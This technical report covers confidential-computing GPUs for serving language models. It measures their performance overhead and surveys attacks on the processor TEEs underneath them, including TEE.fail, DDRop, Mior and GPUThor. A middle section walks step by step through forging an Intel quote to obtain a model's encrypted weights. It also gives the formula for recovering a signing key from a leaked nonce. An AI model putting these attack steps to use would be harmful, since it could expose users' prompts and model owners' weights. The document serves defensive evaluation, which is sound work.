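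Asad and Grunseid call 12 microseconds per launch a minimum and report about 31 when the GPU belongs to a confidential group of eight. They list the 181-launch test as using one GPU, so the higher figure probably does not explain the gap. Nobody has traced that test launch by launch.

The figure of 12 microseconds per launch appears to predict the delay better for vLLM, a program for serving language models. vLLM records its CUDA graphs in pieces, so each step still needs about 185 launches, which predicts a delay of 2.22 milliseconds. With a 9-billion-weight model and eight requests at once, confidential mode added 2.28 milliseconds per step. Asad and Grunseid treat this as confirmation of their model. The match may be partly coincidence, because the same figure accounted for only three-fifths of the delay in their own simplified test, and vLLM has another source of delay.

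### Waiting for each token

After each step, the CPU has to copy the chosen tokens back from the GPU. Normally it requests the copy and immediately starts preparing the next step. In confidential mode, the request does not return until the copy has finished. The copy is tiny, but the CPU cannot prepare the next step while it waits, so the GPU sits idle.

This accounts for much of the loss with stock software. Asad and Grunseid ran Qwen3-8B on one B200 with an unmodified version of SGLang and lost 34 to 39% of throughput in confidential mode. With 64 requests at once, the GPU was busy 57% of the time instead of 74%. Its power draw fell from 687 watts to 543 because it was idle more often, but throughput fell by more, so it used about 29% more energy per token. Asad and Grunseid say that confidential mode does not increase energy use, but they base this on the lower power draw.

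The remedy is to let a separate CPU thread wait for the copy while the main thread prepares the next step. This cut the time per token on one GPU from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, the same as in normal mode. A patched server running a 72-billion-parameter model lost less than 1% of its performance at up to 32 simultaneous requests. Across ten combinations of prompt and answer length, the median loss was 1.2% and the worst was 6.5%.

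Yin and Wang found a simpler partial remedy for vLLM, the option `--no-async-scheduling`, which turns off the overlapping of steps. On a B300 with 128 concurrent requests, Qwen3.6-27B produced 4,522 tokens a second in normal mode and 3,550 in confidential mode. The option raised the confidential figure to 4,104. It would slow a GPU in normal mode by about 8%, so it is worth using only in confidential mode.

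Their investigation also shows that a profiler, a tool that records where a program spends its time, can be misleading. Their profiler attributed almost the entire delay to 1,138 small copies that each allocated new memory, but reusing the memory or combining some of the copies made little difference. The program was probably waiting for something else at those copies.

Speculative decoding, in which a service guesses several tokens ahead and checks them together, can increase the overhead of confidential mode because it requires more exchanges between CPU and GPU. Verma and Drean found that it raised the overhead on one Blackwell GPU from 21–26% to about 70%. It may still save more time than it adds, so operators should test it in confidential mode.

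### The cost of traffic between GPUs

Asad and Grunseid found that encrypting NVLink reduced bandwidth for direct transfers by 11 to 18%. They list a 10% loss for two common group operations, but their listed speeds imply losses of 13% and 16%. Encryption slowed small messages more, raising their typical delay from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds.

Encryption explains only part of this cost. Verma and Drean found a fixed delay of 10 to 15 microseconds per exchange on Blackwell and a similar delay of 9 to 13 microseconds on Hopper, which does not encrypt NVLink. They suspect that firmware inside the GPU causes it. Blackwell also loses the speedup from having the NVLink switches add up the GPUs' partial results, because according to Verma and Drean the switches are outside the trust boundary and cannot work on plaintext.

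This traffic is heaviest while the GPUs process a prompt, since they exchange results for all its tokens at once. A longer answer spreads that overhead over more output. Asad and Grunseid tested MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion weights, on eight GPUs with 32 concurrent requests and 1,024-token prompts. The performance loss was 14.4% for 256-token answers, 10.1% for 512 tokens, 7.0% for 1,024 and 1.1% for 2,048. Single runs varied by about two percentage points, so they repeated the 2,048-token test five times in each mode, in two sessions. The median losses were 3.6% and 2.8%.

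The headline figure of 1 to 3% therefore applies to fairly long answers and moderate load. The loss was 5.4% with the same prompt and answer lengths but 64 or 128 requests at once. A service that classifies documents in a few words could lose much more performance.

Using fewer GPUs for each copy of the model also reduces the overhead. On four GPUs, MiniMax-M2.7 lost only 1.5% and delivered 94% of the eight-GPU throughput. An operator could run two four-GPU copies inside one eight-GPU CVM and serve nearly twice as many tokens, a far larger gain than the saving in overhead. This works only if the model and its KV cache fit on four GPUs.

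GPUs exchange a lot of data at every training step, and Asad and Grunseid attribute all of the training overhead to this traffic. Their 10 to 13% figure covers training with 16-bit numbers and one tuned mixed model. With 8-bit numbers, steps took 24% longer because the calculations sped up but the communication did not. Verma and Drean measured throughput losses of 18 to 21% for full fine-tuning and 30 to 32% for LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. LoRA needs less calculation per step but much of the same coordination.

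### Loading weights and moving caches

The 14-billion-weight model from the earlier example takes up 28 gigabytes. Asad and Grunseid measured large transfers to a B200 at about 10 gigabytes a second in confidential mode, so sending the weights would take about 2.8 seconds. At the 51.6 gigabytes a second they report for normal mode, it would take about half a second. Elsewhere they give the confidential speed as 3.5 gigabytes a second, at which it would take eight seconds, but they don't explain the difference. The delay occurs only when the service starts.

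Encryption on the CPU limits how fast data reaches the GPU. Adding CPU threads does not help, because each session with a GPU, called a CUDA context, uses about one core at a time. Yin and Wang opened several contexts and raised the transfer speed to a B300 from 11 gigabytes a second to 34. Loading a model across several GPUs can also use one core per GPU. A 397-gigabyte model divided among eight GPUs would load in about five seconds if each received 10 gigabytes a second.

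Software can make loading a model take far longer than the transfer speed implies. Yin and Wang loaded a 63-gigabyte model, which should take 6.3 seconds at 10 gigabytes a second. vLLM's default loader took 287 seconds, a better loader took 36 seconds, and one that kept eight contexts ready in advance took 8.4 seconds. The slowest and fastest loaders both ran in confidential mode, so the 34-fold difference between them does not measure the slowdown that confidential mode causes, although Yin and Wang present it that way. They give no loading time without confidential mode.

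Model loading matters most when several models take turns on one GPU. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) tested this on an H100 with three models of 7 to 8 billion weights. Confidential mode reduced throughput by 31 to 41%, but once a model was loaded, it processed requests at the same rate in both modes.

Services that move KV caches to CPU memory and back have a similar problem. Yin and Wang found that restoring a cache on a B300 more than doubled the time to the first token, from 405 to 935 milliseconds. Turning off vLLM's overlap reduced it to 413 milliseconds. Moving less of the cache also helps. On a different Blackwell card, saving only the blocks that requests had used at least twice cut the time from 1,615 to 544 milliseconds.

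PipeLLM (Tan et al., 2024), an early research system for speeding up slow transfers on Hopper, predicts which data the GPU will need and encrypts them while the GPU is still computing. A wrong prediction wastes work because each encrypted message is tied to its place in the sequence. The technique hides encryption time but doesn't remove launch overhead. *LÆGIS* (Yang and Jog, 2026) addresses workloads that exceed GPU memory and rely on unified memory.

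### Comparing the published results

Two further studies measured ordinary serving on one H100. For *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), Wang, Waqas and Smith of Anonym, Mozilla's advertising business, rented machines from Google Cloud. They report throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% as a share of confidential throughput. As a share of normal throughput, the losses are 15.0% and 17.5%.

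*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) compared an H100 on Azure with Intel processors running the model without a GPU. The table gives all throughput results as losses relative to normal mode.

| Source | Hardware | Model | Load | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion weights | 32 requests, 2,048-token answers, patched SGLang | About 3% less throughput |
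| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen3-8B | 16–64 requests, stock SGLang | 34–39% less |
| NVIDIA | B300 server | Qwen3.5, 397 billion weights | 4–256 requests, patched SGLang | 1.0–7.5% less |
| Verma and Drean | Eight B300s | Kimi K2.6 | 1–128 requests, stock vLLM | 30–57% less |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, Intel host | Mistral-7B; Qwen3-30B-A3B | 10 requests a second; 5 a second | 15.0% less; 17.5% less |
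| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100, AMD host | Llama2 7B | Various batch and prompt sizes | 4.4–7.5% less |
| Chrapek and colleagues | One Intel CPU, no GPU | Llama2 7B | 1,024-token prompts, 128-token answers | 5.5–10.7% overhead with TDX; 4.8–6.2% with SGX |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | One H100 | Three models, 7–8 billion weights | Models taking turns in memory | 31–41% less |

Software explains the largest differences. NVIDIA used a version of SGLang adapted to confidential mode, as did Asad and Grunseid, while Verma and Drean used vLLM without such adaptation. Performance fell by 2% or less in only two of NVIDIA's fourteen tests, although the company advertises "98% of performance".

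The performance loss also depends on the amount of calculation per step. Fixed delays are a smaller share of a long step, so large models and busy servers often lose less. Wang and colleagues instead found that the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B lost more than Mistral-7B, and suggested that larger models may need more spare capacity. However, Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only about 3 billion of its weights for each token, fewer than Mistral-7B, so it has less calculation to hide the delays. The different request rates also make the comparison uncertain.

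A faster GPU can lose a larger share of its performance for the same reason. Yin and Wang measured a loss of about 10% on an RTX Pro 6000 and 26% on the much faster B300, though the two tests used different versions of vLLM.

Some of the studies used better-controlled comparisons than others. Chrapek and colleagues compared two types of rented GPU machine, whereas Asad and Grunseid changed the mode on a single server. Yin and Wang had limited time with their B300 and ran most of the tests on it only once.

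The low CPU-only overheads are measured against the same CPU without confidential computing, not against a GPU. Using cloud rental prices, Chrapek and colleagues found that a confidential H100 cost up to twice as much per token as a confidential CPU when handling one request at a time, but the same at 128 requests. The GPU also became relatively cheaper as prompts grew longer. When the model needed two CPUs, TDX's overhead rose to 12–24% and SGX's to as much as 230%.

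The fraction of extra GPUs needed to offset a throughput loss is the loss divided by the remaining throughput. A service that loses 3% needs about 3% more GPUs to handle the same traffic, but one that loses 35% needs 54% more, because 0.35 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 0.54.

### Measuring a service's own overhead

An operator can avoid most of the problems above with this procedure:

1. Use the same server, GPUs, disks and model files for both runs, with the same processor settings. Compare the CVM with an ordinary virtual machine, since running without any virtual machine would add a second difference.
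2. Reboot before every run. Earlier programs can leave a confidential GPU in a faulty state, and Asad and Grunseid once measured a 16% loss that was really 2%.
3. Record the version of the serving software, whether it uses CUDA graphs, and whether it waits for tokens on a separate thread. Test it with overlapping steps both on and off.
4. Measure tokens per second with an ordinary clock. CUDA's event timers are unreliable in confidential mode and can even return negative times. Some serving software uses them to choose the fastest GPU programs, so check that it has switched to the GPU's global timer.
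5. Use prompts and answers of realistic length. A test with 256-token answers could greatly overstate the cost for a service that usually writes 2,000 tokens, and the reverse is also true.
6. Increase the number of simultaneous requests until throughput stops rising. In Wang and colleagues' test of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the confidential server reached its limit first. At 32 requests, its median time to the first token was 20.8 seconds, against 2.9 normally, although the gap was only about 10% at higher loads.
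7. Run each test at least five times and report the median and the spread, along with the delays of the slowest requests.
8. Time start-up separately, including attestation and loading the weights. Asad and Grunseid did not measure attestation or the time a CVM takes to start.
9. Use devtools mode only to find the cause of a slowdown, then switch to full confidential mode and measure throughput again without tracing.

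## Attacks on the processor and memory beneath the GPU

The security of a GPU in confidential mode depends on the CVM that uses it. The NVIDIA driver inside the CVM holds the keys that encrypt traffic to the GPU, and the CPU quote is a remote customer's only evidence that the driver is genuine. An attacker who can read the CVM's memory therefore gets the prompts, the session keys and the key that decrypts the weights without attacking the GPU. If the attacker can forge the quote, they do not need a CVM, because nothing in a GPU's report links it to one.

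Between October 2025 and November 2026, researchers published attacks of both kinds. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues recorded encrypted data moving to and from a server's memory and used it to work out an Intel attestation key. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) stopped chosen writes from reaching memory. *Mior* (2026) describes an attack on AMD servers that doesn't require tampering with the memory hardware.

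| | TEE.fail | DDRop | Mior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made public | October 2025 | September 2026 | November 2026 |
| Affects | Intel TDX and SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX and SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | AMD SEV-SNP |
| Equipment | Interposer and second-hand analyser, under $1,000 | Interposer, $159 in parts | A PCIe card, such as a graphics card |
| Access | Host software, and the open server while recording | Host software and firmware, and one short visit to the server | Host software and firmware |
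| Main result | A key that signs false Intel quotes | False TDX launch measurements | Full access to a CVM's memory, and false measurements |

### Recognising data without decrypting it

The memory encryption in current server processors is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. If a program repeatedly stores either "yes" or "no" at one address, someone watching the connection to the memory chips sees only two different ciphertexts. They cannot decrypt either one, but they can tell when a value repeats, and once they learn what one ciphertext means, they know the other too.

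Chuang and colleagues used this weakness against the software that signs Intel's quotes. Each signature requires a new secret number, *k*. The software processes *k* in small pieces and uses each piece to select an entry from a table. If the pieces were four bits long, the table would have 16 entries, and a 256-bit *k* would take 64 look-ups. The researchers recorded the ciphertext of every entry as the software filled the table, then watched which ciphertext came back at each look-up. This revealed *k*. In the standard signature scheme that Intel uses, anyone who knows *k* can calculate the private key *d*:

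*d* = ( *s* · *k* − *h* ) / *r*

Here *r* and *s* are the two halves of the signature, *h* is the hash of the signed message, and the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a fixed public number. The attack needed only one signing operation.

The researchers extracted the key that an Intel machine uses to certify its quoting enclave. With it, they could certify their own signing keys and sign quotes about CVMs that did not exist. Intel's verification gave the compromised machine the best status, "UpToDate". According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, one forged quote passed with that status even though its measurements were nonsense.

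Earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues spent less than $1,000 and say a hobbyist could do the same.

On AMD's Zen 5 processors, the researchers extracted a signing key from the encryption library OpenSSL while it ran inside a CVM. The processors' ciphertext hiding feature stops the hypervisor from reading a CVM's encrypted memory, but it doesn't stop a device on the memory bus from doing so. The researchers do not report extracting AMD's own attestation key, but a stolen signing key like the one from OpenSSL could be enough for the relay attacks on attested TLS described in the section on connecting the client.

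### A borrowed GPU report

Chuang and colleagues then tested how a forged Intel quote affects GPU attestation, using a programming notebook and a front end for a language model. Both applications were built on dstack, Phala's toolkit for running containers in TDX virtual machines. The researchers presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. Both applications passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no TEE protection.

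The example policy for releasing the weights would not have stopped them either. Suppose the model owner had written it for an Intel server, and the operator has an extracted key:

1. The broker sends the nonce b94c…17e3.
2. The operator passes the nonce to a genuine H100 in confidential mode somewhere else and gets a valid report.
3. On an ordinary computer, the operator creates a key pair and writes a quote with the expected measurement. The 64-byte field contains the correct hash of the nonce, the public key, the GPU report and the workload identity.
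4. The operator signs the quote, and its certificate chain leads to Intel.
5. Every line of the policy passes, so the broker encrypts the weights' key for the operator.

Placing the GPU's report inside the CPU quote does not protect against a forged quote, because the forger also controls the field that holds the report. A combined token from Intel would have the same problem. The GPU and its report are genuine, so NVIDIA has no flaw to fix or certificate to revoke.

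The attacker needs to open only one server, and it does not have to be the one the customer uses. As with the diverted connections described earlier, even a service in a well-guarded data centre is exposed if its clients accept quotes from any genuine Intel processor.

### Making a write disappear

Memory encryption on these servers also does not guarantee freshness, the property that data read from memory are current. If a CVM writes a new value and the write never reaches memory, the processor later reads the old value, decrypts it correctly and continues without an error.

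DDRop's interposer makes a memory module discard a write and hides the error from the processor. Earlier interposers that altered memory traffic, such as Battering RAM, worked only on older DDR4 memory, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). TEE.fail worked on DDR5, which current servers use, but it could only read memory traffic and had to slow the memory down. DDRop runs at full speed, so an outsider is less likely to notice it. Installing it takes minutes, and the rest of the attack happens in software. The $159 cost covers the parts for one device when ordering enough for ten, and excludes assembly and research.

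De Meulemeester and colleagues attacked the tables that record where each CVM's memory is. On Intel servers, the TDX Module keeps these tables encrypted and clears each new one before use. The researchers dropped the clearing writes, so a new table kept contents they had prepared earlier. A CVM under their control could then reach any address in the server's memory, and this step worked every time.

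The researchers used that access to switch another CVM into debug mode. Because each CVM has its own encryption key, their changes to the victim's settings decrypted to random noise, but each attempt had a 50% chance of turning debugging on. The host could then request the victim's memory in plaintext and restore the original settings. The victim kept running, and its later attestation quotes looked normal. In a confidential GPU server, that memory would include prompts and the GPU's session keys, although the researchers do not describe a test with a GPU.

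A forged launch measurement is the more serious result for a key broker. The researchers started their own CVM, which could contain any software, and replaced its recorded measurement with that of a trusted image. The machine then signed a valid quote with the false measurement. The runtime registers would probably not expose the forgery, because software inside the CVM adds their entries, and malicious firmware could record the expected kernel while loading a different one. A key broker would then have no reason to doubt the NVIDIA driver, and everything the driver reported about the GPU could be false.

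TDX has a default mode called logical integrity and an optional, stronger mode called cryptographic integrity. The attack on another CVM's debug setting works only in the default mode, because the stronger mode detects changes made under a different CVM's key. Forging a measurement works in both modes, because the attacker alters a CVM using that CVM's own key. DDRop can also interfere with CVMs on AMD servers, but De Meulemeester and colleagues report forged attestation only for TDX.

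### Breaking SEV-SNP while it starts

SEV-SNP depends on the table that records which CVM owns each page of memory. Because the table is large, it is stored in ordinary memory and protects its own pages as well as the others. *RMPocalypse*, which describes an attack from October 2025, points out that something else has to protect the table until it exists. AMD has the security processor create it.

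Mior, an attack developed by a team at ETH Zurich, interferes at that moment. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the attacker changes the routing inside the processor so that the security processor's writes go to a graphics card's memory instead of main memory. The team believes the security processor reads the values back to check them, and the card can return them. The server starts without errors, but part of the real table remains unset, including the entry that protects the table itself.

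The hypervisor can then rewrite the protections. In one test, the team turned on debugging for a CVM that had prohibited it, then read and changed its memory using the security processor's debug commands. All 1,000 attempts succeeded. In another test, the team copied a harmless CVM's measurement into a malicious one, so the malicious CVM's attestation reports described the harmless image. Both attacks worked with ciphertext hiding turned on.

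*Mior* calls the attack software-only, although it requires a PCIe device and changes to the server's start-up firmware, the BIOS. An operator of GPU servers controls the BIOS and has plenty of PCIe devices, and the attack doesn't require attaching anything to the memory bus. AMD's threat model treats the BIOS as untrusted, so SEV-SNP should withstand the attack.

The evidence comes from a single processor, a Zen 5 EPYC 9135. The team thinks the two previous generations may also be affected but had no machine from either generation whose BIOS it could change.

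AMD has treated Mior as a flaw to fix. It lists a version of its SEV firmware dated 12 August 2026 as part of the fix and scheduled the platform firmware for December, a month after the attack became public. Server makers then have to include the platform firmware in BIOS updates, and operators have to install them, so a rented AMD server may not have the full fix at the end of 2026.

### A series of related flaws

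Mior is one of several recent attacks in which a host misuses AMD's Infinity Fabric, the network that connects the parts of a processor. *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* explains their common cause. AMD designed the network for servers whose BIOS and hypervisor were trusted, and let both configure it. With SEV-SNP, AMD stopped treating either as trusted but still let them change important settings. The security processor still relies on the network to deliver its reads and writes to the right place.

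*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) exploited this assumption by misrouting the security processor's writes. In *Staleus* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026), the writes go to the right place, but a changed setting makes the security processor ignore newer data in the CPU's caches, so it works with outdated information. Another attack, BreakFAST, redirects the security processor's reads and writes into the network's control system.

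The table also lists Skyfall, which has a different cause and comes from a team at ETH Zurich and Google. *SKYFALL* describes how a hypervisor can read data that a CVM has left in the processor's cache.

| Attack | What the host gains | AMD's fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricked | Access to a CVM's memory, and forged reports | November and December 2025 |
| Staleus | Access to a CVM's memory through debug mode | November and December 2025 |
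| Mior | Access to a CVM's memory, and forged reports | SEV firmware in August 2026; platform firmware due in December |
| Skyfall | Saved register contents, including a disk-encryption key in a test | Microcode in August 2026; platform firmware due in November |

The dates for Fabricked come from AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), and those for Staleus from AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access*. These dates are for server processors, and fixes for embedded processors came later.

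Skyfall's result is narrower than the others because the team recovered the disk key by changing the test CVM's kernel to pause while the key was in the registers. The researchers say a real attacker could instead run the CVM one step at a time until the key appeared.

Schlüter and Shinde's Staleus attack requires only control of the hypervisor, and it succeeded every time on both Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors. They told AMD in September 2025, and AMD had fixes ready months before they published. The fixes do not remove the cause these attacks share. Mior exploits a different flaw from Fabricked, so it worked on firmware from both before and after the Fabricked fix. *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* argues that the network's configuration is too complex to test exhaustively, so more flaws of this kind are likely.

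Staleus does not apply to Intel TDX, which has no equivalent of AMD's security processor. An Intel server avoids this group of attacks but remains vulnerable to TEE.fail and DDRop.

### Whether physical attacks should count

Intel and AMD both say that physical attacks on the memory bus are out of scope. For that reason, AMD plans no mitigations for TEE.fail, according to its response, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives the same answer to an earlier report. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that Intel takes the same position and assigned TEE.fail no vulnerability number. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update cannot change the memory encryption in existing processors.

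AMD does not always apply the rule. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another attack that needs physical access and falls outside the threat model, yet AMD released fixes for it as an extra precaution. The difference in treatment may have less to do with the threat model than with firmware, which could fix this flaw but cannot fix deterministic encryption.

The vendors' position makes sense for a company that rents servers from a large cloud provider and worries mainly about intruders or dishonest administrators working remotely. Guards, locked racks and cameras then provide the physical protection that the processor does not. Any threat model also has to exclude some attacks, because no chip can withstand an attacker with unlimited time and equipment.

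De Meulemeester and colleagues object that confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider, which owns the building as well as the software. They say an interposer could be installed by a technician with access to the racks, by someone tampering with the hardware during delivery, or under a legal order. Chuang and colleagues add that many services use TEEs so that their users need not trust the operator. Some of these services let anyone join with a server at home.

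NVIDIA relies on the CPU's memory encryption to stop interposers on main memory, but Intel and AMD exclude interposer attacks from their threat models. A customer who reads only NVIDIA's threat model would think the system protects against these attacks.

The objection is convincing when a service promises that its operator cannot see prompts. On present hardware, the service can accurately promise only that the operator cannot see them without tampering with a server or exploiting an unpatched flaw. The equipment for tampering now costs $159, too little to deter attackers, so the protection depends on who has physical access to the server.

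### Lists of approved processors and proof of location

Researchers and operators have proposed several remedies, each of which works against only some of the attacks.

| Remedy | TEE.fail | DDRop | Mior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept only listed processors | Blocks keys extracted from other processors | Helps if nobody can tamper with the listed servers | No help against the server's own operator |
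| Require proof of location | Helps if the data centre is honest and secure | Helps on the same condition | Little help, since the attack needs no interposer |
| Add freshness to memory encryption | Would stop it | Would stop it | No help |
| Require newer firmware | No fix exists | No known fix | Works once the full fix is available |

Chuang and colleagues suggest that users accept attestations only from a list of processors known to be in secure places. This works because Intel's certificate ties each attestation key to one machine. An attacker who extracts a key from a server at home can use it to sign any measurement, but cannot impersonate a processor on the list.

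Somebody who knows where each processor is, usually the cloud company, has to supply the list. It needs an update whenever a server fails or moves. An attacker who extracts a listed processor's key can use it anywhere, and the list gives no protection against this. A list cannot work on AMD servers whose quotes omit the processor's identifier.

*Proof of Cloud*, discussed earlier for its "mix-and-match" attack, proposes a more flexible method called Data Center Execution Assurance. It combines two sources of evidence. Intel certifies the processor, and the cloud company certifies the server's Trusted Platform Module (TPM). The TPM keeps its start-up measurements in registers, many of which correspond to those in a TDX quote:

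| What started | Recorded in the TDX quote | Recorded in the TPM |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual firmware | Launch measurement | Register 0 |
| Firmware settings | Runtime register 0 | Registers 1 and 7 |
| Kernel and start-up options | Runtime register 1 | Registers 2–5 |
| Applications | Runtime register 2 | Registers 8–15 |

A verifier checks that the two sets agree. Many machines start the same firmware, so a match alone would prove little. The design therefore also uses software inside the CVM to link the two pieces of evidence, which blocks the mix-and-match attack.

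Most rented machines have only a virtual TPM, usually provided by the hypervisor, and a compromised hypervisor could undermine it. For customers who rent a whole physical server, the design also measures the hypervisor as it starts and locks the virtual TPM's signing key to that measurement. *Proof of Cloud* reports a working version on Google Cloud servers with Intel TDX and a formal proof that the link holds when the host's software is malicious. The method does not yet cover AMD, because SEV-SNP has no equivalent of Intel's runtime registers.

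The design treats the data centre as a neutral third party, on the grounds that a cloud company would lose far more in reputation and future business than it could gain by attacking its own servers. This assumption is reasonable when an AI company rents machines from a large cloud company, since the user then learns that the AI company has no physical access. It is less convincing when the cloud company runs the AI service itself, and it does not account for a bribed technician or a court order. If the link to the TPM fails, the customer still has the ordinary protection of the CVM.

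With proof of location, users therefore have to trust a named operator instead of an unknown one. This is an improvement for most customers, but the service can no longer claim that its users need to trust only the hardware.

### Fresh memory and new firmware

Better memory encryption would stop these two interposer attacks without relying on the data center's physical security. A processor can keep a counter for every block of memory and use it in the encryption. Each write then produces a different ciphertext, which defeats the table-matching in TEE.fail. An old block no longer matches its counter, which defeats DDRop.

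There are too many counters to fit inside the processor, so they are also kept in main memory, where an attacker could replay them. A second layer of counters can protect the first, and so on up to a single record that never leaves the chip. If each 64-byte record protects eight others, the records take up about 73 megabytes in 8 layers for 512 megabytes of memory, and about 146 gigabytes in 12 layers for a terabyte. Reading a block can mean checking several records.

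Intel's SGX for personal computers had stronger encryption but covered at most 512 megabytes of memory. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel gave up the guarantees of that encryption on servers to cover as much as a terabyte. They say combining those guarantees with the larger capacity needs more research. Any solution will need new processors, so today's servers will remain vulnerable as long as they are in use.

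Randomised encryption without freshness would add less overhead and would stop TEE.fail's method, but not DDRop, which does not need to identify what it discards.

If firmware can fix a flaw, the relying party can refuse older versions. AMD publishes the minimum security versions that quotes should report after the Fabricked fix, including hexadecimal 5 for EPYC 9005 processors and 1C for the 9004 series. This check does not protect the relying party if the chip's root secret has leaked, or between an attack's publication and the arrival of a fix.

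Revoking a certificate is a weaker remedy for an extracted key, because somebody first has to notice the theft. TEE.fail only records traffic, and the compromised machine still received Intel's best status. Once Intel knew that a key had leaked, it could revoke that machine's certificate. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* counts every TDX processor since the fourth Xeon Scalable generation as affected, so revoking the certificates of all vulnerable machines would end TDX attestation.

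### Rowhammer on graphics cards

None of these attacks targets the GPU itself, but GPUThor, from researchers at the University of Toronto, attacks the GPU's memory with a technique called Rowhammer. Memory chips store bits in rows of cells, and reading one row many times in quick succession can flip bits in neighbouring rows. A program can use this to change data that it has no permission to write.

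According to The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026), researchers tested four NVIDIA workstation cards with GDDR6 memory. With error correction off, they produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flipped bits per gigabyte. An earlier attack by the same team had produced 16. Turning on error correction stopped that earlier attack, so NVIDIA recommended the setting in July 2025.

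Error correction on these cards repairs one flipped bit in a protected block and detects two. Three flipped bits can make it change the block to a wrong value without warning. When the researchers attacked one section of an RTX A6000's memory for a day with error correction on, they caused 11 errors that the card detected but could not repair, and one silent error. Each detected error stopped every program on the card until the card was reset. The team also used GPUThor to take control of the computer containing the card.

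The researchers did not test an H100 or B200, which use HBM rather than GDDR6, so the result does not show that either GPU is vulnerable in confidential mode. The attacker also has to run a program on the target GPU. In confidential mode the host cannot submit one, because the GPU accepts work only from the CVM, and users of an inference service normally send text rather than GPU programs. The attack's main benefit is control of the host, which confidential computing already assumes the attacker has.

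The risk is greater for a service that lets customers run their own GPU code inside a shared CVM. One customer's program might flip bits in another's data or in the weights, and neither the launch measurement nor the GPU's report would change. GPUThor also shows that error correction, which was designed for accidental faults, is not a reliable defence against deliberate ones. NVIDIA protects HBM with a firewall rather than encryption, so no cryptographic check would detect a Rowhammer attack that worked on HBM.

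Of the GPUs on NVIDIA's list of supported platforms, the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell is the most similar to the tested cards, because its memory chips are also outside the GPU package. But it uses a newer type of memory and encrypts memory traffic. Encryption usually turns a single flipped bit into a block of random data, which would make precise changes harder but would not prevent crashes or damaged weights.

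## Judging a deployed inference service

If nobody has tampered with the server and every signature in the CPU quote and the GPU report is genuine, the user knows the hash of the software that the machine started, but not what that software does with a prompt. In November 2026 two companies that sell inference in TEEs, Phala and NEAR AI, disclosed break-ins that could have let intruders read users' requests, although the TEE hardware had not failed in either case.

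Attestation gives at best a partial answer to each of the user's remaining questions:

| Question | Evidence that would settle it | What attestation adds |
|---|---|---|
| Does the running image match the published source? | A reproducible build | The measurement to compare with the build |
| Does the software keep or export prompts? | A review of the source, or a proof about it | Confirmation that the reviewed code is the code that started |
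| Is the advertised model loaded? | A published hash of the weights | The hash, if the measured software calculates and reports it |
| Who can change the service or look inside it? | Release rules, a public log of images, and a list of administrative functions | The debug settings of the CVM and the GPU |
| What reaches other systems? | The image's network rules, and evidence about each recipient | The network rules, if they are part of the image |

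### From source code to a measurement

In the running example, the approved image has the measurement 7c1e…a94f. Anyone who builds the image from the published source should get the same number, unless stray differences such as timestamps change it. A reproducible build removes these differences by fixing the version of every tool and library, setting all timestamps to a constant and adding files in a fixed order.

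Most users will never build an image themselves and will rely on others to do it. An operator could exploit this by publishing a clean image for reviewers while connecting one targeted user to a machine running a different one. A transparency log, a public list whose entries nobody can remove unnoticed, makes this much harder. The client program refuses any image not in the log, so an operator who wants to use a spying image has to publish its measurement permanently.

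The log combines its entries into a single hash, called the root. For four images *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, with hash function *H*:

root = *H*( *H*( *H*(*a*), *H*(*b*) ), *H*( *H*(*c*), *H*(*d*) ) )

To prove that *b* is in the log, the operator sends *H*(*a*) and *H*(*H*(*c*), *H*(*d*)). The client calculates the root from these and *b*, and compares it with the root the operator signed. Doubling the log adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log of a million images needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. A similar proof shows that a new root extends an old one. A dishonest operator could still keep two logs and show one only to the victim, so independent witnesses have to compare the roots that different people receive.

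The log preserves the evidence, but somebody still has to read the code. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, found little professional scrutiny of the software behind Phala, NEAR AI and Venice, a reseller of private inference. The one exception was a 2025 audit by the security firm zkSecurity of dstack, the toolkit all three rely on. Volunteers do most of the checking, and none of the private inference providers Miller knew of had a bug bounty that covered this software.

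### Which model is answering

A launch measurement normally leaves out the weights because they are too large to load at that point and are often secret. The measured software has to hash the weights as it loads them, then either compare the result with a value fixed in the image or add it to the quote. Some services skip this step. *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) describes an earlier audit of six TEE-based inference systems that found nine recurring kinds of failure. In some cases, verification passed even though the service used the wrong model or nobody had checked the settings used to generate the answer.

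With an open-weight model, a user can download the developer's files and hash them. Providers often serve a compressed version, which stores each weight in fewer bits and has a different hash, so they would need to publish the compressed files or the exact method of making them. With a secret model, a user can use the hash only to check that the weights are the same as yesterday's, or the same as those an outside evaluator tested.

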